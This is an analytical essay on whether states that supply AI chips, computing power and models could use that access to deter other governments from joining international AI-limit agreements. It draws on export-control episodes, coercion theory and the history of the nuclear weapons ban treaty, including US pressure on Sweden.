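# Access to chips, computing power and AI models as leverage against states that join agreements to limit AI

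## The coalitions, the suppliers and the question

A few states, and the companies that operate under their laws, supply most of the world's advanced AI chips, much of its rented computing power and nearly all of its strongest AI models. A growing number of governments want international limits on the development and use of AI. Could the suppliers use their position to keep other states out of such agreements? The worry has a precedent in nuclear diplomacy. In 2017 most of the world's states adopted a treaty that bans nuclear weapons for its members, and every member of NATO, the alliance that relies on American nuclear protection, has stayed out. A government might similarly stay out of an AI agreement because it fears for its supply of chips and models. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have lost access to AI because it joined such an agreement, so the evidence is indirect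 and comes from older treaties and from restrictions that suppliers imposed for other reasons.

An *AI-limit coalition* is a group of states that commit, by treaty or declaration, to prohibit or restrict some kinds of AI development or use. A *supplier state* is one that can legally stop chips, chipmaking equipment, cloud services or models from reaching other countries. A *target state* is one that a supplier state tries to influence as it decides whether to join a coalition. *Access leverage* is the influence a supplier state gains by making supply depend on the target state's decision.

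### What a coalition might ask of its members

Most current initiatives require little of their members. On 9 November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered about fifty political leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video to agree the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) and agree to publish non-sensitive findings. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to keep mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training. Governments and companies are also to warn one another of serious incidents. The text prohibits no capability and sets no deadlines, so the Paris Call barely qualifies as an AI-limit coalition.

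The list of signatories grew quickly. The first version, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. A day later the Dutch government's list also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. By 23 November Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). As of 10 November, the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, three of the main American suppliers, signed the declaration even though their own government has not.

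An earlier statement had drawn a wider group. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission jointly published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want mandatory testing before companies release a model. They also want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The signatories include Western allies such as Germany, Australia and Canada, but also Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

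On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a framework for managing AI risks. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, with support for countries that cannot manage these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) both report that he urged states to develop the framework within a year. But the UN's own news service, carried by allAfrica, quotes a call to "begin discussions". There is no treaty text yet, so no government could lose access for signing one.

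Campaigners want firmer commitments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which scientists and former politicians launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI uses and behaviours everywhere. A year after the launch, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put a narrow version of the idea to the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he proposed agreements every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

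The strictest proposals would control activity in data centres and laboratories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit that some well-known models had passed by 2025. It would also restrict some research and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites.

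How much a coalition asks of its members will affect how a supplier responds. A supplier state has little reason to punish a country for sharing test results, but far more reason to object if members promise to cap training or to shut non-compliant models out of their markets. Macron has already suggested something like a market ban, which would use the leverage that buyers hold. He told the Bridgetown summit that agreeing to the Paris Call's principles should be a condition of access to markets.

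The American government rejects international control of AI. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that his country wanted no part in any "globalist scheme" for controlling it, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). But rejecting such a scheme is not a threat to penalise the countries that join it.

### Who supplies chips, computing power and models

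A frontier model depends on a long chain of suppliers, and different states control different links. The chain starts with chip design. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run large models. Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei leads in China. According to Leicht's *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), Nvidia still had no real competitor at the top end in mid-2025, though rival chips were beginning to relieve the shortage.

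Chip factories in turn need specialised equipment. The hardest machines to replace use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. American and Japanese firms make much of the other equipment, such as tools for etching and inspection.

Most of the chips are made in Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures the majority of the leading designs. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. But American export rules cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so Washington can block sales of hardware that never enters the United States.

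The finished chips go into data centres, thousands at a time, and concentration is easiest to measure at this stage. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), assembled a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. In early 2025, the United States had about 75% of their combined performance, China had about 15%, and all other countries combined had roughly 10%. However, the dataset covers only part of the world's capacity, and companies have built a great deal since. It also records where the clusters are, not who owns them. An American company's data centre in Europe counts as European capacity, although the US government has considerable legal power over the company that runs it.

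Cloud companies rent this capacity out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest providers outside China. Their customers often have *remote access*, meaning they use chips over a network while the hardware stays in a data centre elsewhere. Models are at the end of the chain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to theirs through online interfaces and can also withdraw it. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek instead publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone with enough hardware can download and run. No supplier can switch off a downloaded copy. In July 2025 Leicht estimated that the best open-weight models were roughly half a year behind the frontier.

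The United States is thus a supplier state at nearly every link. China has its own, weaker version of most of the chain. Leicht thought in 2025 that China was too far behind in chips and models to run a restrictive export policy. The Netherlands and Japan control equipment that chipmakers everywhere need, and both had signed the Paris Call by 10 November. A country can therefore be a supplier at one link and a possible target at another.

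### Why states without a frontier laboratory matter

Most governments will never oversee the training of a frontier model, but their hospitals, banks, ministries and armies increasingly use AI, and their companies compete with foreign firms that use it. Leicht examines the options of "middle powers", by which he means advanced economies without frontier systems of their own, roughly the G20 minus the United States and China. They can apply AI well in particular industries, or trade on their data, natural resources or place in the supply chain. He argues that all these strategies require computing power, model weights and access to advanced systems, none of which middle powers control.

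That description is slightly too strong. A country that makes indispensable chip equipment has some control over computing power, even if using that control would be slow and costly. France and Canada also have their own model developers, Mistral and Cohere, which both signed the Paris Call. The description is still fair for most countries, and Leicht expects low-income countries to have the fewest options.

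Dependence on suppliers also affects a coalition's own work. Evaluation is central to both the Paris Call and the September appeal, and a government cannot evaluate a frontier model it cannot use. A supplier that cut off a member state would hurt that country's economy and might leave its safety testers without current models to test.

Several leaders recognise the problem. Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed regional pools of AI chips that countries could share, Xinhua reported, and Macron told the General Assembly that every region should develop its own computing power and models. Access leverage raises the fear that someone else will turn off a model a country relies on, but the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, was concerned about a model that her country could not turn off. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for a foreign company's models in an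 emergency, she agreed, and said that a buyer's ability to stop using the product had to be a condition of sale.

One reason for a coalition to want members that build no frontier models is that developers can move restricted work to countries outside it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from people who favour a halt, but the same reasoning applies to milder rules. Any country with cheap electricity and a friendly government can host a data centre, so a coalition that leaves out the likely hosts leaves developers a way around its restrictions.

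Markets are another reason, because Macron's idea of making safety principles a condition of market access would have little effect if only a few small economies adopted it. Leicht adds that a great power's own AI strategy could suffer if important partners moved towards its rival or refused to adopt its rules. That gives these states some influence over both powers.

At this year's high-level week of the UN General Assembly, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Yet Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never taken part in any discussion on AI. Many governments are choosing their position for the first time, and a supplier would find it easier to influence them before they commit to one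 publicly.

Such states might still be unable to restrain frontier AI development by themselves. Without the United States or China, a coalition would have no direct authority over most of the laboratories it worries about. It would have to influence them through markets, equipment and the location of data centres, and it would need many members to do so.

### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting access leverage to keep states out of AI-limit coalitions rests on five claims:

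1. Target states depend on a few suppliers for chips, computing power and models.
2. Those suppliers can withhold access selectively, from one country and not from another.
3. They would tie access to membership of a coalition.
4. Target states would believe the threat.
5. Target states could not cheaply replace what they would lose.

The supply chain strongly supports the first claim for most countries. However, dependence on a supplier does not determine how hard it is to replace. A ministry that runs everything on an American model today may be able to move to a Chinese open-weight model within months, if it has the chips to run it and can accept a somewhat weaker system. A cut-off would hurt more if chips were scarcer or if the best closed models were further ahead of the best open ones.

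The argument depends on the supplier state restricting countries because they join the coalition. If it restricts everyone, or restricts countries for reasons unrelated to the coalition, a government gains nothing by staying out.

The third claim is the most doubtful, because it concerns what suppliers want. Leicht distinguishes several ideas of what "winning" the AI race could mean. A government that sees AI mainly as a weapon will share it only with trusted partners. A government that wants market share will be reluctant to turn customers away, since they may buy from a competitor. A government that wants a sphere of influence has the most reason to attach political conditions to exports. The United States and China already sponsor partnerships that could carry such conditions. The United States leads Pax Silica, which deals with supply chains, and China backs the Shanghai-based World Artificial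 Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In 2025 Leicht read the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a plan for market share, though he also found American policy unsettled.

Governments can also misjudge what suppliers intend. A government may stay out of a coalition because it expects punishment that no supplier has planned or mentioned, in which case the coalition loses a member although the third claim is false. Or a supplier may fully intend to cut a country off but fail to persuade anyone that it would accept the lost sales.

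The record so far is mild evidence against the strongest version of the argument. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, both keen buyers of American AI technology, signed the September appeal, and Bahrain later signed the Paris Call. But neither text asks for much that Washington would feel a need to punish, so the signatures are weak evidence of how these governments would treat a binding limit. Failures to sign are even harder to interpret, because a government that stays away for fear of losing its chip supply has every reason to give another explanation, and from outside it looks much like a government that was never interested.

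## What counts as leverage over a decision to join

Access to chips, computing power or AI models gives a supplier leverage over a state's decision to join an AI-limit coalition only if the state knows, or has reason to suspect, that its supply depends on that decision. The supplier can threaten to stop selling the state chips if it joins, or offer to sell it more if it stays out. Either way, the state would have better access outside the coalition than inside it because of the supplier's policy.

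The clearest public example so far is President Trump's threat in August 2025 to all countries with digital taxes or regulations that he considered unfair to American technology companies. He said he would impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to them "unless these discriminatory actions are removed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens additional tariffs on countries imposing digital taxes on US tech*. He specified the penalty, the behaviour that would trigger it and how to avoid it. He was not talking about AI treaties, but a government that joined one binding American developers might reasonably wonder whether he would treat that as the same kind of offence.

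Trump wanted governments to undo something they had already done. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military coercion, calls this kind of demand compellence, as distinct from deterrence, which discourages an act that has not happened yet. Keeping a state out of a coalition is deterrence, while pushing a member to withdraw is compellence. Deterrence is usually easier because the party making the threat can wait indefinitely and the forbidden step, such as signing a treaty, is generally obvious. Compellence needs a deadline, and the target often cannot tell how far it must retreat to satisfy the demand.

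### Restrictions and decisions that resemble leverage

Security restrictions can reduce a country's access to chips as much as carrying out a threat would, so they are easy to confuse with leverage. A US Commerce Department rule of November 2026 restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The administration wants to stop China from reaching American chips indirectly, including through remote access, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Buyers in the five countries may find chips harder to get, but nothing suggests that their governments could avoid this by staying out of an AI agreement. There would be reason to suspect leverage if two countries with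 similar smuggling records were treated differently after one of them joined a coalition, or if fixing the security problem did not restore supply.

Some conditions on access serve both security and political aims. Sam Winter-Levy, in a December 2024 article for the Carnegie Endowment, discusses G42, an Emirati technology company that reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while the American government considered export licences for its partnership with Microsoft. The government had a security reason to want the equipment gone, and it also drew an important Gulf company away from China. If the licences depended on what G42 did, the government had leverage over the company's choice of Chinese suppliers, but this is weak evidence that such leverage would affect a state's decision to join a treaty.

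A supplier can also reward countries for joining a group of its own, such as Pax Silica, without penalising membership of anything else. Such a reward has no bearing on membership of an AI-limit coalition if members can accept it too, but it works as a penalty if they cannot. Under the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025, most countries could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips between 2025 and 2027, and twice as many if they signed an agreement with Washington, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). If Washington made a similar offer today but refused to sign with coalition members, a country that joined the coalition would forgo up to 50,000 chips. A country that holds both commitments, or one that Washington turned down with a stated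 reason, would help show which case applies.

Sometimes two commitments conflict. A country that has promised an ally an unmonitored military data centre could not also sign the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would put nearly all top-end chips under monitoring. An ally that points this out is describing a real conflict, not adding a penalty for joining. A draft American letter of August 2026 is harder to judge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Pax Silica*, reports that it warned 35 countries, all signatories of Pax Silica or a related AI statement, that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. Since Pax Silica is non-binding, a strict legal conflict seems unlikely. To check, one would have to compare the texts for something that one requires and the other forbids, and then ask whether an exemption would remove the conflict. A supplier that cannot name the conflicting clause,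 or refuses such an exemption, is probably making a threat. Sweden faced a similar question about its military ties when it decided not to sign the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Finally, a government may hold back even though nobody has threatened its supply. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. Trump's threat to restrict chips came two months later, so it cannot explain the decision. Euronews (2025) reports that Canada wanted to placate Trump and get a better trade deal, so the pressure was over trade. Britain kept its own 2% tax and still secured a trade deal. Evidence that Canadian officials also worried about chips would have to come from papers from before June that mention supply, or from a private American message.

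Fear of this kind becomes leverage when the supplier encourages it on purpose. Schelling notes that a government may choose to be unclear in order to make its opponent more anxious. A supplier that repeatedly declines to say whether treaty members will keep their licences may be doing this.

### How a supplier comes to have this power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why a few governments can threaten so many others. Economic networks consist of nodes, such as banks or internet exchanges, and the ties between them. Newcomers tend to connect to nodes that already have many ties, because that is where the other users are, so a few nodes grow into hubs. Companies build these hubs to save money or gain customers, but governments with authority over them can later use them for political ends.

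They can do so in two ways. A government can collect information from what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. It can also deny others the use of the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It carried its first message in 1977 and by 2016 served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. Banks everywhere came to depend on it, and when the United States and its European allies agreed, they could read its records and exclude a country's banks. Much internet traffic passes through American companies, and the United States could obtain information from them, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make them cut off whole countries. A state therefore needs legal or physical control of a hub,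 and laws and agencies that allow it to act. Where several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

Controlling a hub gives a government more than the power of a large market or a sole seller. A country that buys all its gas from one neighbour is vulnerable to that neighbour, but a government that controls a hub can interfere in dealings between two other countries, as the United States does through its rules on foreign-made chips.

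The theory fits cloud services and closed models well, since the provider can see which accounts are active and can close them. It fits chips less well, because a chip already installed in a foreign data centre will usually keep working after exports stop, so a cut-off mainly hurts countries that need to expand or replace their hardware. A downloaded open-weight model does not depend on a hub. Control of the supply chain is also divided among countries. According to the 2025 Carnegie Endowment article, Japan and the Netherlands might stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, or even relax their existing controls on China, if Washington restricted its allies too severely.

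*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. A government in that position has the means to make threats, but whether it makes them depends on its aims.

### Control, promotion and leverage

American policymakers disagree about what AI exports are for. Winter-Levy's 2024 Carnegie Endowment article sorts their views into three strategies, and the 2025 article he co-wrote calls the corresponding aims control, promotion and leverage.

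These aims largely match Leicht's three ideas of winning the AI race, which are control (keeping the best technology among trusted allies), promotion (seeking market share) and leverage (attaching conditions to sales). Supporters of control tend to expect dramatic advances soon, and worry that a host country could steal model weights or seize a data centre. Supporters of promotion want foreign customers to build on American technology before Chinese companies reach them. Promotion's supporters come mostly from business, along with analysts who think AI will spread slowly, more like electricity than the atomic bomb.

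A government could demand many things in return for access. Winter-Levy mentions distance from Huawei, military basing rights and support for American positions in UN votes. The 2025 article adds looser regulation of American technology companies. A demand to stay out of an AI treaty would fit easily among these.

A supplier could also use its leverage in favour of limits. Winter-Levy cites the researchers Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, who want Washington to grant chips and model weights in return for safety measures such as incident reporting and protection against theft. A supplier that shared their priorities might use access to bring countries into a coalition. Leverage over access threatens coalitions to limit AI only if the supplier wants to bargain and dislikes the limits. The present American government has made clear that it dislikes international control, but its export policy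 has mixed all three aims.

The legal form of a restriction reveals little about its aim. Washington could require a licence for every chip sold abroad because it means to refuse most applications, or because it wants every government to negotiate. The 2025 article makes this point about such a requirement and adds that an administration might signal both intentions at once. What officials offer in exchange for a licence is better evidence of the aim than the text of the regulation.

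### A rule for the decision

From the target's side, the choice comes down to whether the benefits of membership exceed the extra loss that membership would bring. A state joins if

b > (p − q) × L × (1 − a)

where

- b is the value of membership to the state, including any safety it gains and any influence over the coalition's rules;
- p is the chance that it loses access after joining;
- q is the chance that it loses access even if it stays out;
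- L is the size of the loss if access stops, on the same scale as b;
- a is the share of that loss the state can make good from other suppliers or its own resources.

The rule comes from comparing the state's expected loss if it joins with its expected loss if it stays out. A cut-off does damage of L × (1 − a), because the state replaces part of what it loses. The state expects to lose p times that amount if it joins and q times that amount if it stays out. Only the difference between these expected losses should affect its decision, since it faces the rest of the risk either way. Both p and q are the target's own estimates, which may differ greatly from what the supplier intends.

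If L is 10 and a is 0.3 for some country, a cut-off would do damage of 7. Suppose the country puts its chance of losing access at 40% if it joins (p) and 10% if it does not (q). The deterrent is then (0.4 − 0.1) × 7, or 2.1, and the country joins only if membership is worth more than that. If q rises to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the deterrent falls to 0.7, so a coalition worth 1 to this country would now attract it when it would not have before. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured p or q for a real government.

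The country is worse off in the second case, where its expected loss if it stays out rises from 0.7 to 2.1. But the supplier has less leverage, because leverage depends on how much the country gains by obeying, and that gain is now much smaller.

The three policy aims also differ in the gap they create between p and q. A supplier that wants control refuses everyone outside its trusted circle, so p and q are both high for those countries. One that wants promotion sells to nearly everyone, so both are low. In either case p and q are close, which gives the supplier little leverage. Only a supplier that bargains tries to make p much larger than q. However, a policy of control also becomes leverage if the supplier uses treaty membership to decide who belongs in its trusted circle.

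The loss can be partial. Leicht expects a supplier that cares mainly about sales to manipulate the flow quietly, as major oil producers have done, which would mean a smaller L and probably a less visible threat. The replaceable share, a, can change too. Before the First World War, Britain controlled most of the world's submarine telegraph cables, and Farrell and Newman mention that Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. If our country raised a from 0.3 to 0.6, the deterrent in the first case would drop from 2.1 to 1.2. But a can also fall without any action by the target. Leicht points out that China might publish fewer of its near-frontier models if misuse became too damaging, which would leave every buyer with a weaker alternative.

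### Why indiscriminate cut-offs weaken leverage

Every threat needs an *assurance*, a believable promise that a state which complies will keep its access. Schelling explained that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". A guard who warns that he will shoot if an intruder takes another step is also promising, usually implicitly, not to shoot if the intruder stops. An intruder who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. In the rule, a weak assurance appears as a high q.

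The numerical example exaggerates the effect because it holds p at 0.4 while q triples. If a supplier cuts countries off at random, coalition members run that risk too. Adding a random risk of about 22% to the existing ones would raise q from 0.1 to 0.3, but it would also raise p from 0.4 to about 0.53, leaving a deterrent of about 1.6. The deterrent would fall to 0.7 only if the country concluded that cut-offs had less to do with membership than it had thought. Erratic behaviour weakens leverage either way, but a single unexplained cut-off might not weaken it much.

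Strong states succeed at coercion only about a third of the time, according to Brown University's *The Art of Coercion*, a summary of a book by the political scientist Reid Pauly. In the book's conclusion, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly (2025) blames weak assurances for many of these failures. In one of his cases, South Africa refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because its leaders believed that sanctions over apartheid would continue whatever they did about nuclear weapons. The outside powers wanted South Africa to join, but the same reasoning would apply to a supplier that wanted a country to stay out of a treaty. If Washington threatened to cut off a country's chips unless it stayed out of the treaty, dropped a digital tax and removed Chinese equipment, giving up the treaty alone would bring no relief.

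Pauly also discusses an extreme case of access leverage, the American oil embargo on Japan in 1941. The United States supplied about 80% of Japan's oil. When Japanese diplomats offered concessions, President Roosevelt added conditions. Leaders in Tokyo came to believe that the embargo would continue whatever they conceded, and they chose war. Pauly accepts that no theory of coercion fully explains that decision, but the case shows that a powerful supplier may gain little if the buyer sees no way to restore supply.

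A powerful supplier's assurances are harder to believe, because a supplier that wins one concession easily may soon ask for another. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested this in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, using a survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to islands administered by Japan. The researchers varied which country was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had pressed for more. Greater Chinese power made China's threat more believable and its assurance less believable, while having kept the earlier bargain made the assurance more believable. Respondents were most willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threat and the assurance.

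This evidence comes from members of the public responding to a dispute over islands, so it may not fully apply to ministers in a dispute over chips. The researchers think leaders would react in the same direction, though perhaps not to the same degree. If they are right, a dominant AI supplier needs a record of leaving compliant countries alone.

The United States has a mixed record as a reliable supplier. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) argues that each reversal of export policy makes it less credible in that role. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two strongest models. The order lasted 18 days, according to *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026). Staying out of every AI agreement would not have protected a government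 from that order. Rewards can be slow even after compliance with a specific request. Microsoft was still waiting for licences after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment, and Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that China used the delay to portray Washington as unreliable.

A supplier may also raise q without meaning to. The 2025 Carnegie article warns that negotiating with dozens of countries at once could overwhelm the officials who decide on licences, and exports might then stop. Foreign governments would find it hard to tell a backlog from a refusal, and the backlog would also affect countries that had done everything Washington asked.

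### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a state as a single decision-maker with one estimate of each quantity. Real governments answer to voters and companies that would bear different shares of the loss. A bank that runs on an American cloud service may lobby against a treaty whose benefits are spread across the population. Public threats can also make a government less willing to give in, because giving in looks weak at home. The day after Trump's threat over digital taxes, a European Commission spokeswoman replied that regulating economic activity on its own territory was the EU's "sovereign right", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EU Defends Digital Taxes After Trump Calls Them Unfair on US* (2025). An analyst could add national pride to b, but adjusting b after every surprise can make the rule fit any decision.

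Reputation matters because the parties will meet again. Cebul and colleagues describe earlier work by the political scientist Todd Sechser, who argues that weak states sometimes resist strong ones to discourage further demands. Cebul and colleagues think the weak state may instead expect those demands whatever it does. On either view, a government might join a coalition despite losses that would be too great under the rule, applied to this decision alone. The supplier also has to consider its other customers, who may start looking for alternatives if it carries out a threat and may ignore its next threat if it doesn't.

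The choices of other states affect almost every term. A coalition with many members can restrain developers better, which raises b. A supplier may also be unwilling to cut off forty customers at once, which lowers p. Each government therefore has to guess what the others will do. Several might stay out because each expects to be alone, even though all would join if they were sure the others would.

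## How alliance ties kept states out of the nuclear ban

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, from hosting another country's, and from helping anyone else do any of this. All the nuclear-armed states and most NATO members boycotted the negotiations, according to NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. A UN conference adopted the text on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and the treaty took effect in January 2021. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, partly because it thought the text was incompatible with NATO membership, according to UI, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs.

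Most of the absent allies rely on *extended deterrence*, a nuclear-armed state's promise to defend an ally, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* counts 33 states under such protection. The United States protects 32 of them (29 NATO members, Australia, Japan and South Korea), and Russia protects Belarus.

### Which allies stayed out

The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). None of the 33 protected states is among them. By the end of 2025, 99 of the 155 countries that rely only on non-nuclear defence had signed or joined, according to Norwegian People's Aid. In the 2025 UN General Assembly vote on the treaty, every protected state except Australia and Belarus voted no.

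Governments that seek nuclear protection usually believe in it, so alliance pressure cannot explain the whole gap. In November 2026 Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, refused even to send an observer to the review conference. He said that Japan needed extended deterrence and that attending "would send the wrong message", according to Jiji Press's *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (2026). Global Issues' *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (2026) reports that his government is also considering an emergency exception to its own rule against bringing nuclear weapons into the country. Japan therefore seems to be acting more from its own belief in nuclear protection than from alliance pressure.

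Norway sent observers to the nuclear ban meetings in 2022 and 2023 but not in 2025. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, attributed the change to heightened threats and the need for NATO unity, according to *Norway Skips UN Nuclear Ban Talks* (Teige, 2026). He has also cited Russia's war against Ukraine and Russian nuclear threats. The war made alliance protection more valuable to Norway, so it could have led Norway to stay away even without an American warning.

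Some allies of nuclear powers did join. Kazakhstan belongs to a Russian-led military alliance and is a party to the treaty, and Kyrgyzstan, another member of that alliance, signed in 2025. Both had already promised, under a regional treaty, not to assist or encourage the development or possession of nuclear weapons. The Philippines and Thailand, long-standing American allies, are parties too, though Norwegian People's Aid does not count either as being under nuclear protection. Of the three Pacific island states that leave their defence to the United States, Palau joined, the Marshall Islands are undecided and Micronesia votes against. States that depend on a nuclear power's army or money evidently have some choice about joining, but so far no state with an explicit nuclear guarantee has done so.

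### Whether an ally could legally join

The treaty does not forbid alliances, but under Article 1(1)(e) members may not "assist, encourage or induce" any activity it bans. Norwegian People's Aid argues that a NATO member could join the treaty and stay in the alliance if it left nuclear planning and stopped endorsing the use or possession of nuclear weapons on its behalf. It could withdraw that endorsement in a footnote to alliance documents, as members have done on other subjects. By the organisation's count, all 33 protected states would have to change at least those two practices. Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Türkiye would also have to get rid of the nuclear weapons they host.

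Several governments read their obligations differently from Norwegian People's Aid, which supports the ban. Eide says that joining would conflict with Norway's alliance commitments. The treaty allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from the assistance clause. Even if it could, an exemption might not be enough politically. The review conference closed on 4 December with a declaration that included the phrase "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). A NATO member taking part would have had to reject either that wording or NATO's strategy.

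### Sweden's vote and the American letter

Sweden offers the best evidence on pressure because it voted for the treaty and had no nuclear guarantee to lose. In 2017 it was outside the alliance, but it trained with NATO and bought and developed equipment to work with NATO forces. It stood to lose ordinary military cooperation and the chance of joining NATO later.

When Sweden voted for the treaty in July 2017, its diplomats said that parts of the text fell short of Sweden's wishes and that the government would study it further, according to the Swedish Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Inquiry into the consequences of a possible Swedish accession* (2017). In August the foreign minister, Margot Wallström, nevertheless announced her ambition to sign. A review would come first, with particular attention to military cooperation with the United States, according to *Swedish Foreign Minister wants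 to sign the ban*, published by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN). Wallström wrote that an initial assessment showed this cooperation could continue.

The US Defense Secretary, Jim Mattis, then wrote to his Swedish counterpart, Peter Hultqvist. Defense News, citing the daily Dagens Nyheter, reported that Mattis had warned that signing the ban could affect Sweden's privileges as a close NATO partner, which were due for renewal that October, and would rule out future membership. Dagens Nyheter also cited a source who feared for joint arms projects. Svenska Dagbladet also took the letter to imply that Sweden might not receive American military support in a crisis, according to The Local's *US Defence Secretary Mattis warned Sweden not to sign anti-nuclear weapons treaty*.

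NATO's members endorse nuclear deterrence, so Mattis could present the loss of future membership as a conflict between two commitments. Ending arms projects is harder to explain that way, and would be a penalty for signing unless the projects involved nuclear weapons. The Pentagon would not discuss the letter, but a spokesman said the treaty might affect America's ability to cooperate with states that joined it, which could mean either a legal obstacle or a threat.

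Jim Townsend, a former Pentagon official responsible for NATO policy, doubted that the Swedes would believe Mattis's warning. He told Defense News that Sweden was a close friend in a dangerous neighbourhood and that downgrading the relationship could damage America's own security. But even a modest chance of losing American help against Russia may have been enough to keep Sweden from signing, since signing would have brought it little immediate security. The assurance that cooperation would continue if Sweden didn't sign was also easy to believe, because Washington only had to maintain the cooperation already in place.

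After the American ambassador to NATO, Kay Bailey Hutchison, warned that signing would cause problems with the alliance, Wallström replied on television, "We do not care about threats", Daily Sabah reported. Not all of her colleagues backed her. *Sweden's Choice*, a September 2017 commentary by Emil Dall for the British defence institute RUSI, noted that Hultqvist, the recipient of Mattis's letter, reportedly opposed signing and that the prime minister had kept quiet.

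### The inquiry and the refusal to sign

In October 2017 the Swedish government asked Lars-Erik Lundin, a former ambassador, to examine what joining the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) would mean. In January 2019 he concluded that Sweden should not join the treaty "in its present form", according to the *Report for the Swedish parliament on Swedish accession to the TPNW* (2019) by SLMK, a group of Swedish doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons.

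Many of the objections in Lundin's *Utredning av konsekvenserna av ett svenskt tillträde till konventionen* (2019) were unrelated to American displeasure. Lundin noted that the treaty has no complete verification system of its own and bans nuclear tests without specifying how to check for them. It also does not require its members to belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1970 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons, so a country could leave the NPT and remain in the ban. The treaty does not mention the stricter inspection agreements that the International Atomic Energy Agency introduced in the 1990s after problems in Iraq and elsewhere.

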